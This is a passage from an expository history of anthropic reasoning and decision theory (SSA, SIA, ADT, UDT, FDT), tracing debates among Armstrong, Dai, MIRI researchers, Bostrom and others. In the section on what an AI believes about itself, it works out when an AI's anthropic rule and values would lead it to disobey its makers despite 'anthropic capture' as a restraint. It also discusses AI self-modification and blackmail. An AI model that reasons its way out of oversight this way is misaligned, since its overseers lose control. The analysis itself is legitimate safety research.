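| Himself, or his exact copy if only the copy exists | ½ × 1 − ½ × L | 1 |
| The total winnings of all the philosophers | ½ × 10^24 − ½ × L | 10^24 |
| Only his own particular body | ½ × 1 − ½ × 10^−24 × L | 10^24 |

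Armstrong discusses the first two rows. The selfish philosopher knows that 10^24 others will win if he does, but he does not care about their winnings, so he bets at even odds. The total utilitarian accepts the enormous odds because any win in the larger universe happens 10^24 times. Armstrong thought this was no stranger than maximising expected utility when payoffs are huge and probabilities are tiny. As in Dai's 2009 version, anyone who still finds the bet absurd is objecting to the ethics of adding up small gains. An altruist would also not wrongly count on selfish philosophers to bet with him, since their different goals would lead them to decide differently.

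The third row follows from the report's definition of physical selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher loses nothing he cares about if the universe is small and somebody else is the only philosopher in it, so he bets as a total utilitarian would. Armstrong's even odds therefore hold for only one of his two kinds of selfish agent.

### Two coupons and the end of humanity

Armstrong addresses the Doomsday argument by offering an average utilitarian a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if X happens, an event that would ensure humanity's survival. The other pays £1 if Y happens, an equally probable event unrelated to survival.

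Let both probabilities be 1/2, and suppose survival would multiply the number of humans who ever live by ten. Take the smaller population as the unit, so that £1 raises average welfare by 1 if humanity dies out early and by 1/10 if it survives. The coupons are then worth

- survival coupon: ½ × 1/10 = 0.05
- unrelated coupon: ½ × (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 0.275

The average utilitarian values the unrelated coupon 5.5 times as much as the survival coupon. Someone who cared only about the money would have the same preference if she gave survival a probability of 1/11. SSA gives that same probability after starting from even odds and shifting towards the smaller population. With Bostrom's totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people, the unrelated coupon is worth about 500 times as much as the survival coupon.

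Yet the agent always gives survival a probability of 1/2. She prefers the unrelated coupon because it sometimes pays out when there are few people, and a pound then raises the average more. A total utilitarian values both coupons at 50 pence. Armstrong concluded that the apparent fear of doom is a quirk of average utilitarian preferences, and that nobody has reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities warrant.

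A reader of *Anthropic Decision Theory VI* raised a version that is harder to treat as a matter of taste. If the reference class contains only people who know the Doomsday argument, it began in 1983 and will probably end this century. The reader asked whether to spend more on preventing a disaster within twenty years, since the disaster would kill them. Someone asking that wants to know how likely the disaster is, which they can't learn from an account of average welfare.

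Another LessWrong reader showed that an agent with no interest in averages can also bet on doom. Suppose civilisations contain an average of either 200 billion observers or a trillion times as many, and an agent who knows only that she exists considers the two equally likely. Almost everyone in the small civilisations, but almost nobody in the large ones, will be among the first quadrillion of their kind. She pays 50 pence for a slip worth £1 if civilisations are small and she is among the first quadrillion, and 25 pence for a slip worth 50 pence if she comes later.

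If her rank is high, she gets back 50 of her 75 pence. If it is low and she still thinks the chances are even, she will sell the first slip for the 50 pence she paid for it. Either way she loses 25 pence. To avoid this, she must demand nearly £1 for the slip when her rank is low, and so bet as if civilisations were almost certainly small.

This result depends on her starting odds. An agent betting at SIA's odds would begin almost certain that civilisations were large, and learning that her rank was low would bring her back to an even chance. A selfish agent's bets on extinction therefore also depend on which kind of selfishness she has.

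The same reader set the example in an infinite universe, where a total utilitarian cannot compare the bets because the gains and losses both add up to infinity. If the agent counts only the bets within some distance, and then lets the distance grow, she gets SIA's odds by adding up the results and SSA's by averaging them. Armstrong noted that ADT, unlike SIA and SSA, can cope with infinitely many observers if agents' utilities are bounded. This condition excludes total utilitarians, whose utilities are unbounded.

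### Bostrom's other cases

In 2018 Armstrong applied ADT to more of the paradoxes. In one, Adam and Eve want to sleep together but don't want a child. A serpent uses SSA to assure them that a pregnancy leading to billions of descendants is almost impossible.

Suppose sex adds 1 to the couple's combined welfare and has a 1/2 chance of causing a pregnancy, which would lower their combined welfare by 1,000 and lead to a billion descendants. If they are average utilitarians, they count sex without pregnancy as a gain of 1/2 and sex with pregnancy as a loss of about a millionth, because the loss is averaged over a billion people. The expected gain is about 1/4, so they take the serpent's advice even though they believe the chance of pregnancy is 1/2.

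A reader suggested replacing the chance with two actual couples, one of whom will conceive, and thought this made it clearer that a couple relying on SSA makes a mistake by its own standards. The change also leads average utilitarians to abstain instead, because the two couples now gain 2 and lose 1,000 in the same world, which lowers the average.

Similar reasoning applies to the world government UN++, which plans to create many more people after a gamma-ray burst. If these people are as happy as everyone else would have been, a population a thousand times larger makes the burst's effect on average welfare a thousand times smaller. An average utilitarian government would therefore have a reason to adopt the plan, even though it helps nobody the burst has hurt.

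Katja Grace had developed a Doomsday argument that also follows from SIA. We see no other civilisations, so some obstacle, known as the Great Filter, must stop almost all of them from spreading through space. Many civilisations reach our stage before dying out if the filter comes late, but few get this far if it comes early. SIA favours a late filter, which would still be ahead of us, because it leaves more observers like us.

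Armstrong's version has a donor who can give X now or Y in twenty years. Early and late filters are equally probable, and a late one brings a 99% chance of extinction before the twenty years are up. Suppose a late filter means a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage, with donors who all decide alike. A total utilitarian then waits only if

Y × (1 + 1,000 × 0.01) is greater than X × (1 + 1,000),

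which means that Y must be more than 91 times X. On the outside probabilities alone, a donor concerned with a single civilisation would wait for about twice X. The total utilitarian gives so much weight to the late filter because most of the linked donations happen there.

### What should you expect?

Dai explained UDT's view of the Presumptuous Philosopher to a reader by describing a bet on the size of the universe as a transfer of wealth between possible worlds. Average and total utilitarians judge such a transfer differently. Most people have both average and total utilitarian intuitions, which would explain why SIA seems right in some thought experiments and absurd in others. The reader had hoped for "a grand resolution" and felt cheated.

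Another contributor found it ironic that Dai had invented UDT to make sense of anthropic reasoning when it mostly pushed the problem "under the rug". Dai replied that he had not tried to hide this, and pointed to his 2009 post on how UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones. The critic could not accept that such problems have no definite answer. The critic argued that anyone who went through many copying experiments would observe some frequency of results, and that nobody knew what it would be or whether it would depend on the thickness of the silicon in the computers.

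Dai answered with a case in which the remembered frequency is a bad guide. Each round begins with one person, A. An experimenter makes two copies, B and C, and asks all three to guess whether they are A. He then tells them who they are and makes a duplicate of each, who gets a cake if the original guessed right. He then deletes everyone except A, who goes on to the next round. A remembers having been A every time, but guessing "not A" wins two cakes a round and guessing "A" wins one.

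The critic said that changing the frequency by killing observers was cheating. Dai suggested bringing the deleted people back and averaging what they remember, but this still gives a figure close to 100%, since each of them was A in every round but the last. The critic preferred to count every occasion on which someone learns their label. The label is A on a third of those occasions, which agrees with the better guess, though the critic admitted that this figure might be wrong too. Dai had shown that remembered frequencies can mislead someone who has to choose, but he had not said what the three people should expect to hear when the experimenter tells them their labels.

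Armstrong had a similar argument in 2014 with Manfred, the reader who had found the counterexample to his principle of isomorphic decisions. Manfred held that probabilities encode what you know about events, however you use those probabilities, and that Beauty can sensibly ask how likely she is to see "Monday" if she looks at the internet. Armstrong replied by asking whether you have a 50% chance of dying soon if two identical copies of you are about to merge into one. He argued that once people can merge, the probability of seeing something can differ from the probability of remembering it, even though what happens is clear to an outsider. Manfred agreed that there may sometimes be no definite number of copies, but pointed out that the Sleeping Beauty problem involves nothing so strange.

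A later critic said that ADT mixes up anthropics and morality, and that being able to model one as the other does not make them the same. Armstrong thought this was unavoidable. He gave "what do I expect to see?" an exact meaning by attaching a penalty to wrong predictions. When there are several copies, someone has to decide whether to add or average their penalties. Adding gives SIA and averaging gives SSA, as with Briggs's measures of accuracy. Another reader defended Armstrong by noting that every decision theory needs values as an input. This is a good defence of ADT as a theory of choice, but the critic can still ask why a belief about a coin should depend on how someone combines the penalties for error.

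### Who counts as "me"?

In 2011 Armstrong had treated a selfish agent like an average utilitarian, so in the incubator she would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket on tails. Dai asked what she would pay for a ticket on heads after learning that she was in the first room. Armstrong found that her preferences change when she learns this. Before she knows her room, she plans to buy at any price below 67 cents, because on tails there is only an even chance that she will be the one who pays. Once she knows she is in the first room, she counts the whole loss on tails and pays no more than 50 cents. Someone could therefore make 5 cents from her by selling her the ticket in advance for 60 cents, payable if she is in the first room, and buying it back for 55 when she finds out that she is.

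In Dai's second example, which involved no copying, an experimenter tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed and tells one person the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But suppose you average only over the people who might be you, meaning those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, they gain 1 − x each if the coin landed heads, and the one person who heard "heads" falsely loses x if it landed tails, so your limit is 50 cents. In an infinite universe somebody makes every possible observation, so an agent who reasoned this way would never change her odds. Armstrong got 99 cents by averaging over all hundred people, but Dai replied that Armstrong's paper applied a different rule to selfish agents.

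The paper prompted Dai to write *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- It values its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal.
- It has fixed preferences about the world that include a detailed description of itself.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

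The first and third agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would want to change themselves. Dai gave a simpler example in the comments. You are about to be copied, and one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other. Beforehand you want it to choose the 2 units, but it will take the 1 if it values only its own perceptions. The second agent avoids this conflict, but humans are not born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. A person who started as the third kind could freeze their present values, or decide that the changes to their values had been mistakes and undo them, though undoing them all would leave no selfish values.

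*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a 2014 post by a reader called Beluga, argued that Armstrong's price was wrong. In Beluga's example, each of two cells holds a gnome that was there before the coin toss and adopts the goals of any human who appears in its cell. A human is twice as likely to appear in a given cell on tails, so a gnome that sees one gives tails a probability of 2/3, which is ordinary updating because the gnome existed all along. The gnome would therefore advise a selfish human to pay up to 67 cents, and Beluga saw no reason for the human to ignore that advice.

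The same reasoning wrongly gives a price of 80 cents for a total utilitarian and 67 cents for an average one. A commenter called lackofcheese explained that the error, also found in Psy-Kosh's marble problem, comes from leaving out the gnome in an empty cell, who should share a utilitarian's concern for the human next door. Including that gnome brings the prices back to 67 and 50 cents. If the humans are selfish, a gnome in an empty cell has nobody to care about, so leaving it out doesn't change the price.

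Beluga also thought that a selfish agent's betting odds were the best translation of "what is the probability of tails?" into a decision. If so, the argument would lead from ADT back to SIA, and selfish people would make the Presumptuous Philosopher's bets.

Armstrong accepted the argument in October 2014, but found that a second kind of selfish agent still pays 50 cents. In his 2017 report, the two kinds became the physically selfish agent and the psychologically selfish agent. He argued that there is no fact about which one is truly selfish, because ordinary selfishness describes preferences only in worlds where each person has a single future, and both agents extend it consistently to worlds with copying. The psychologically selfish agent would happily step into a teleporter that scans its user, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original, while the physically selfish agent might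 refuse.

One reader objected that agreement on familiar cases doesn't settle whether new cases have a best answer. Two people who agree that sparrows and crows are birds may disagree about whether the first penguin they see is a bird, and one of them may still be right.

Lackofcheese found a problem with a third kind of selfishness, in which you average over everyone who might currently be you. Suppose the two possible people are called Jack and Roger. Before learning your name, you would pay 50 cents for the ticket on tails, but you know you will be willing to pay 67 cents afterwards, whichever name you hear. Armstrong replied that this rule does not assign consistent values to worlds, so it isn't a utility function.

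In January 2015 Manfred proposed treating selfish preferences as an extension of TDT. The agent would use one measure for what its strategy brings about and another for which person it is likely to be, then choose the best strategy for that person. TDT covers what the agent's computation controls, but the agent also needs to know whose benefit to count, which is difficult when its choice changes the number of copies. If pressing a button creates a thousand copies of you, the chance that you are one of them depends on whether you press it, so you can't work out who you are first and then choose on that person's behalf.

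In his report, Armstrong infers identity from preferences, so people who care about different future selves can have different concepts of who they are. He considers selfishness an unstable concept because agents who could change their definition of it would want to do so.

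## 2009 to 2015: why both groups thought this mattered for AI

Few people can change what they want, but a program with access to its own code might be able to, and both groups expected such programs to become very powerful. In late 2009 Salamon's call for visiting fellows listed decision theory and anthropic inference among the "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". The phrase implies that building an AI involves answering questions in these fields, as people in both groups argued. It also implies that work on these questions won't bring a dangerous AI any closer, which Dai, who had done as much of the work as anyone, came to doubt.

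### Copies in practice

The drug in the Sleeping Beauty problem is hypothetical, but operators routinely erase a program's memory by restoring it from an earlier saved state. They can also start any number of identical instances. Suppose a company will run one instance of a program if a test fails and a thousand if it passes, and the two results are equally likely. An instance that does not know the result is in the same position as a person in the incubator thought experiment. Under SSA, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to a pass, and under SIA, 1,000/1,001.

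In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein returned to the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, in which causal decision theorists refuse to cooperate and do worse than if they had cooperated. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that the opponent only has to be similar, in answer to the common objection that exact copies are rare. Against a player who matches your choice 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and refusing is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the other player matches you more than 75% of the time. An AI's programmers know its inner workings and might predict it that well, so it could be in a prisoner's dilemma with them.

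This is a good reason to care how an AI treats its copies and predictors, but a weaker reason to care about its anthropic probabilities. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma already know there are two of them. Self-locating belief matters when the number of copies, or what each one sees, depends on something the AI doesn't know. Engineers could often remove that uncertainty by giving every instance a clock and a serial number, although Dai's two numbered copies still needed a way to coordinate.

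### Agents that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that an agent expecting many offers like counterfactual mugging would rewrite itself to pay. LessWrong's wiki page on UDT presents this as a safety problem. An AI that disapproves of its own future choices has an incentive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky. Designers therefore have a reason to start with a decision theory that the AI would have no incentive to replace.

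Testing alone will not tell them whether they have found one. Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, was meant to produce an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A powerful AI might also face situations its programmers never imagined, so they need to understand why it would choose well there.

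Soares and Fallenstein then asked why the AI could not improve its own decision theory. Suppose an agent that follows CDT is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If it can rewrite itself before it is copied, it will become an agent that cooperates, because the copy will then cooperate too. If it can rewrite itself only after it is copied, it won't, because it thinks the change would have no effect on what the copy does.

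A CDT agent free to rewrite itself would become one that always makes the choices with the best causal effects, as judged from the moment of rewriting. The new agent would do well in every problem like Newcomb's that began after the rewrite, but badly in any that began before it.

Someone with the original code could exploit this. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher has copied the code of a wealthy AI and written a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once the researcher releases the virus, only a payment of $100 million from the AI can stop it. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if the AI is sure to pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

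The agent should rewrite itself to refuse payment. The researcher could work out from the original code that it would do this, and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on the old code, which it can no longer affect. If the virus is coming anyway, it would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An agent that regards its choice as the output of a computation expects the researcher's copy to reach the same conclusion, so it rewrites itself to refuse and loses nothing.

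EDT has a different weakness. In one example, an AI assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the AI perfectly, demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the demand pays, because paying is proof that there is no scandal. Its expected loss is therefore 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses has an expected loss of only $0.6 million.

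Neither argument uses anthropic probabilities, but the gap in the repair to CDT is similar to one Armstrong found in the incubator problem, where nobody exists early enough to make a commitment. Armstrong addressed his with a separate principle, while Soares and Fallenstein needed agents to consider the logical consequences of their choices as well as the causal ones.

Soares and Fallenstein conceded that a true CDT agent is impractical, since it would need complete knowledge of the world, but they expected practical systems that approximated CDT to approximate its mistakes too.

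The alternative they favoured, a version of UDT that searches for mathematical proofs, was unfinished. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, it looks for a policy that it can prove leads to that outcome, and it adopts the first one it finds. In retro blackmail, the possible losses are $0, $100 million and $150 million. It can prove that refusing leads to no loss, so it refuses.

This works only if a proof exists, and finding out whether one does requires a halting oracle. The agent can also lose to a less capable opponent. In a game that Vladimir Slepnev described, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. A person who has heard that UDT is good at prediction writes 9. The UDT agent predicts this and writes 1, since anything higher would leave it with nothing.

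In 2015 MIRI, Arif Ahmed, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh organised a conference at Cambridge University called *Self-prediction in decision theory and artificial intelligence*. At least six of its talks addressed questions from MIRI's research agenda. Soares spoke on theories of counterfactuals, Slepnev on decision-making based on logical counterfactuals, and Armstrong on ADT. The conference also gave academic philosophers a chance to hear about the work, as Chalmers had wanted.

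### What the AI believes about itself

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed decision theory and epistemology as separate parts of an AI's design. Under epistemology he included the AI's prior probabilities and its theory of anthropics. He warned that a flawed decision theory could lead to catastrophe. Researchers had discovered many of the problems with the leading theories only recently, so there might be others nobody had noticed.

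An AI can correct many of its mistakes by observing the world, but mistakes in its starting assumptions may survive. Dai's black-box example from 2005 showed this for a prior that gives the truth a probability of zero. Anthropic rules are also hard to correct, because repeating the Sleeping Beauty experiment does not settle the dispute between SSA and SIA. An AI with the wrong rule could not discover its mistake that way.

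In 2009, Yudkowsky worried about a rule that would lead someone to conclude they were a Boltzmann brain. Bostrom later considered a related possibility that might be useful, which he called anthropic capture. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation behaves in the way it expects the simulators to reward. This could restrain the AI even if there is no simulation.

Whether it works can depend on the AI's anthropic rule. Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to a million simulated copies of itself existing alongside the real one, and the remaining probability to only the real one existing. By disobeying its makers, it would gain 10 units of whatever it wants if it is real and lose 1 unit if it is simulated.

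| | Probability of being simulated | Expected value of disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with only its copies in the reference class | about 0.1% | about +10 |
| SIA | about 99.9% | about −1 |

These figures assume that the AI counts only its own gains and losses. With ADT, an AI that adds up the results for all its copies values disobedience at 10 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 = −990, and obeys. An AI that cares only about events outside simulations values disobedience at +10, and disobeys. Designers who relied on anthropic capture would therefore need to know how the AI reasons and what it values. They would also need the AI to imagine simulators who share the designers' goals, since it could just as well obey imaginary simulators who are cruel.

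### Leaving the choice to the AI

Bostrom suggested that designers might avoid choosing a decision theory directly. They could tell the AI to work out which theory they would have wanted after thinking about it at length, and to use that one. He thought the first design could be imperfect as long as it was sound enough for the AI to recognise and repair its own faults.

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that this might be necessary if the theoretical problems proved too hard. But the designers would first have to trust the AI to make that decision well, and nobody knew whether existing decision theory was good enough even for that. If they used CDT in the meantime, they would still have to specify which part of the machine counts as its action, and how to account for a computation that makes its own hardware overheat. MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence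 with Human Interests*, has a section called "Research that Cannot be Delegated".

Paul Christiano, who had been a research associate at the Singularity Institute, thought that designers probably could delegate decision theory. His proposal, *Indirect decision theory* (2015), begins with an AI that chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[U(w), if the AI does a],

where U(w) is how good a person would judge the world w to be after an ideal process of reflection. Someone has to decide what the "if" means, and that is the dispute between CDT, EDT and their rivals. Christiano's alternative is to have the AI estimate how good the person would judge each action to be after the same reflection. If U′(a) is that judgement, the AI chooses the action with the highest value of

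E[U′(a)].

The "if" is no longer there, and the people reflecting on the action can settle questions of decision theory as part of judging it. Until the AI knows what they would conclude, it acts on its best estimate.

Christiano argued that these people need only be as wise as the AI. They would not have to foresee every consequence of every action, because a consequence that the AI cannot anticipate won't affect its estimate. He was less sure that a powerful AI would work by listing its actions and picking the best. It would also have to decide what to think about, and understanding decision theory might help to explain how its parts together form an agent with goals. He considered this the best reason to study the subject now, but called the case "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed".

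Christiano's method removes the "if", but until people have done the reflecting, the AI still needs beliefs about what they would conclude. An AI that concludes from its anthropic rule that it lives in a simulation may be mistaken about who those people are. The proposal is therefore a better answer to the argument about decision theory than to the one about priors and anthropics.

### Evolution and the difficulty of AI

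Oxford also used anthropic reasoning for forecasting. Bostrom had written about how long humanity might last, and he and Shulman then applied the same tools to whether people would soon build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that evolution produced human intelligence blindly, so engineers should be able to do it on purpose before long. Moravec compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aircraft.

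The argument assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that our own existence may be poor evidence for this. Whether intelligence develops on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence favours neither hypothesis. SIA favours the first by a factor of about 10^1000, because the first implies many more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured the second by a trillion trillion to one, someone using SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve. This is the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning with a much larger number. Shulman and Bostrom left the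 choice between SSA and SIA open, but recognised that many people would object to settling a question about biology with so little regard for the evidence.

SIA does not simply favour whichever theory makes intelligence easiest to evolve. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few observers would live on a planet this old and see no sign of other civilisations. Katja Grace had argued that SIA favours a late Great Filter, and she thought this should also make us doubt that anyone can build an AI powerful enough to cross interstellar space.

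Shulman and Bostrom thought another effect of SIA might make Grace's point irrelevant. If simulated observers could greatly outnumber real ones, SIA can turn a small suspicion that we live in a simulation into near certainty. The empty sky might then be part of the simulation. The same reasoning would also make it more likely that AI is feasible, since advanced AI would make it easier to simulate a large population.

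Reasoning with SSA requires a closer look at Earth's history, because every step that intelligence depends on must have happened among our ancestors, however unlikely it was, but didn't have to happen again in other species. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since developed memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants evolved intelligence separately too. These repeated cases are evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

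Steps that all these animals share could still have depended partly on luck. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they may have been very improbable. An octopus's brain might work in a way that cannot scale up to human intelligence. No other living species has reached human intelligence, although humans may have prevented this by driving out their rivals.

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. Since intelligence appeared fairly late in the period when Earth could support it, he concluded that it usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that we were lucky.

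But the same model limits how many lucky steps there could have been. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing them all by time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, the share of successful planets that finish as early as we did is

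(4.4/5.5)^n = 0.8^n.

For seven steps this is 21%, as Robin Hanson had calculated. For a hundred steps it is less than one in a billion, so observers would almost always appear much closer to the end. Under the model, it is also unlikely that more than one such step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This is encouraging for AI if the hard part is whatever distinguishes a human brain from a chimpanzee's, but not if the hard part is something all animals with brains share.

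Shulman and Bostrom concluded that SIA strongly supports the assumption that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while SSA gives mixed, perhaps moderate, support. Even with that assumption, copying evolution might be impractical. They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, when the fastest supercomputer performed about 10^16. A century of progress at the usual rate would not have closed the gap, although engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. The disagreement between SSA and SIA gave AI forecasters a practical reason to study anthropics, whether or not an AI would ever need the answer.

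### Helping the wrong project

Some people on LessWrong doubted that unusual decision theories mattered much for building AI. One commenter thought the basic theory was simple, since an agent only has to maximise expected utility, and the hard part was doing this efficiently. The commenter added that developers could leave the odd cases until they had smarter machines to help, and that nobody would buy a machine that didn't work. Someone replied that AIXI would go badly wrong even with unlimited computing power, largely because of its decision theory. Retro blackmail also concerns a fault that stays hidden until someone exploits it, so customers wouldn't know to reject the machine beforehand.

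In early 2012, in a LessWrong discussion titled *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, Dai said he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. A friendly AI would also require solutions to many other problems, so the chance of building one would be tiny even with a complete decision theory. An unfriendly AI could do without most of those solutions but might still need a decision theory that was "right enough". Because so few people were working on decision theory for AI, he thought their choices could make a real difference.

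He wanted to postpone the work until people could run human minds on computers or make themselves more intelligent. In the meantime, he thought the only safe topics within friendly AI were ethics and the study of how philosophy works.

One participant in a related exchange showed that research could do harm overall even if it raised the chance of friendly AI by a larger factor than the chance of unfriendly AI. In the participant's example, research makes a friendly AI ten times as likely and an unfriendly one 1.1 times as likely. If the chances start at 0.1% and 50%, they rise by 0.9 and 5 percentage points. Another participant, who disagreed, replied that a 10% boost from decision theory would be a lot, and that the subject also attracted talented people to AI safety.

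Dai's opponent in the 2012 discussion thought decision theory was inseparable from friendly AI, because the work helped clarify what beliefs, decisions and preferences are. He also thought waiting was less safe than it seemed, because avoiding a catastrophe for some years does not prevent a later one, whereas a working friendly AI would provide lasting protection. He suggested continuing the research without publishing it, if necessary. Dai replied that secrets are hard to keep and that secrecy would reduce the research's benefits.

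MIRI addressed part of this worry by limiting its technical research agenda to tools for building aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. Decision theory does not fit that description easily. An AI that pays blackmailers loses money whatever its goals are, so a theory that stopped it from paying would be useful to any developer.

Dai also questioned the plan behind the research. In *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field* (2026), he criticised Yudkowsky's early idea of racing to build a friendly AI before someone else built an unfriendly one. Despite his doubts, his name had appeared on the list for an upcoming MIRI workshop. When a LessWrong reader asked why he was going, he replied that he was human and had conflicting motivations, and that he was really curious about where the participants would take decision theory.

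## 2017 to 2026: whether an agent should update on its own existence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 as a successor to TDT. An agent that follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. They argued that such an agent does better than a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem, better than an evidential one in cases like the chewing-gum gene, and better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver who can read your intentions will rescue you from the desert only if you will pay him once you reach town. An agent that updates on having reached town sees no reason to pay, so the driver leaves it in the desert. An FDT agent pays because, like a UDT agent, it still gives weight to what would have happened if it had seen something else.

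Academic philosophers were slow to take the theory up. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he had recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revisions. The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the seven journals that had turned down Armstrong's paper on ADT, did publish another defence of the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

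### The bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill explained why he rejected the theory. Carl Shulman had suggested he write it as a quick way to find out what academic decision theorists and the LessWrong community disagreed about.

In MacAskill's main example, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box.

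An agent using FDT takes the left box. A policy of taking the right box always costs $100, while taking the left one costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake. Judged in advance, the left box is therefore better unless the agent values its life at more than $100 × 10^24, or $10^26. MacAskill thought this absurd for someone who can see the bomb. He proposed a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best one.

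Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that choices should be judged by their expected utility under the prior probabilities that define the problem. People who take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. Demski compared MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The comparison is inexact because the person looking at the bomb, unlike the gambler, can still pay $100 to avoid the loss.

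MacAskill also objected to judging choices by a prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Judging by the prior, you should apparently still eat avocado. Demski answered that a policy can specify different actions depending on what you learn, and the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like. Dai had shown in 2009, with his example of an urn of red and white balls, that an updateless agent learns from ordinary evidence in this way.

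According to another reply, evidently by Dai, the reason to take the right box depends on what the simulated person saw. If the simulation showed an empty left box, you would have taken that box in the simulation, so a real bomb can only be the predictor's mistake. An agent using UDT then takes the right box, as MacAskill wants. If the simulation showed a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the real person or the simulated one. A selfish person could reason that the right box is the safe choice, because a simulated person loses nothing by paying for it, since the simulation ends as soon as they choose, while a real person who takes the left box burns.

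UDT cannot give that answer, because its utility function applies to whole histories of the world and doesn't specify which person in them is you. Dai thought this was a problem for people, who may well have selfish values, but not for an AI, whose designers need not make it selfish. He agreed when someone pointed out that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left box before looking, but he did not know what to say to a person who had made no commitment and now preferred to live.

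MacAskill's other main objection was that FDT depends on whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, and there may be no fact about that. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and omit it where ours has one. The two machines compute different things if the sign means "negative" there, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive". Most ways of predicting people also do not involve running their algorithm. A predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two can do better than chance, and FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes against her.

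Demski accepted that this was a serious gap, but said he needed facts about which computations are running anyway, partly to deal with anthropic uncertainty. Counting copies requires knowing what a copy is, regardless of whether the count is used in a probability or a decision. The two sides have not moved much since. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating these theories as accounts of commitment.

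### Keeping the belief and changing the action

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended SIA in a series of posts in 2021 and in an Oxford thesis. He treated it as a theory of what to believe and mostly set aside the question of how to bet.

One of his arguments uses a version of Sleeping Beauty in which she wakes on both days however the coin lands. She should give each of the four possible wakings a probability of 1/4. If she learns that this is not the Tuesday waking after heads, three equally probable wakings remain, and heads has a probability of 1/3. In another case, ten people exist for certain, and God tosses a coin and gives a red jacket to one of them at random on heads, or to all ten on tails. If you find you have a red jacket, tails seems much more likely, because you were certain to get one on tails and had only a one-in-ten chance on heads. SIA gives tails a probability of 10/11.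 Someone who considers only that at least one person has a red jacket stays at 1/2, since that was certain either way.

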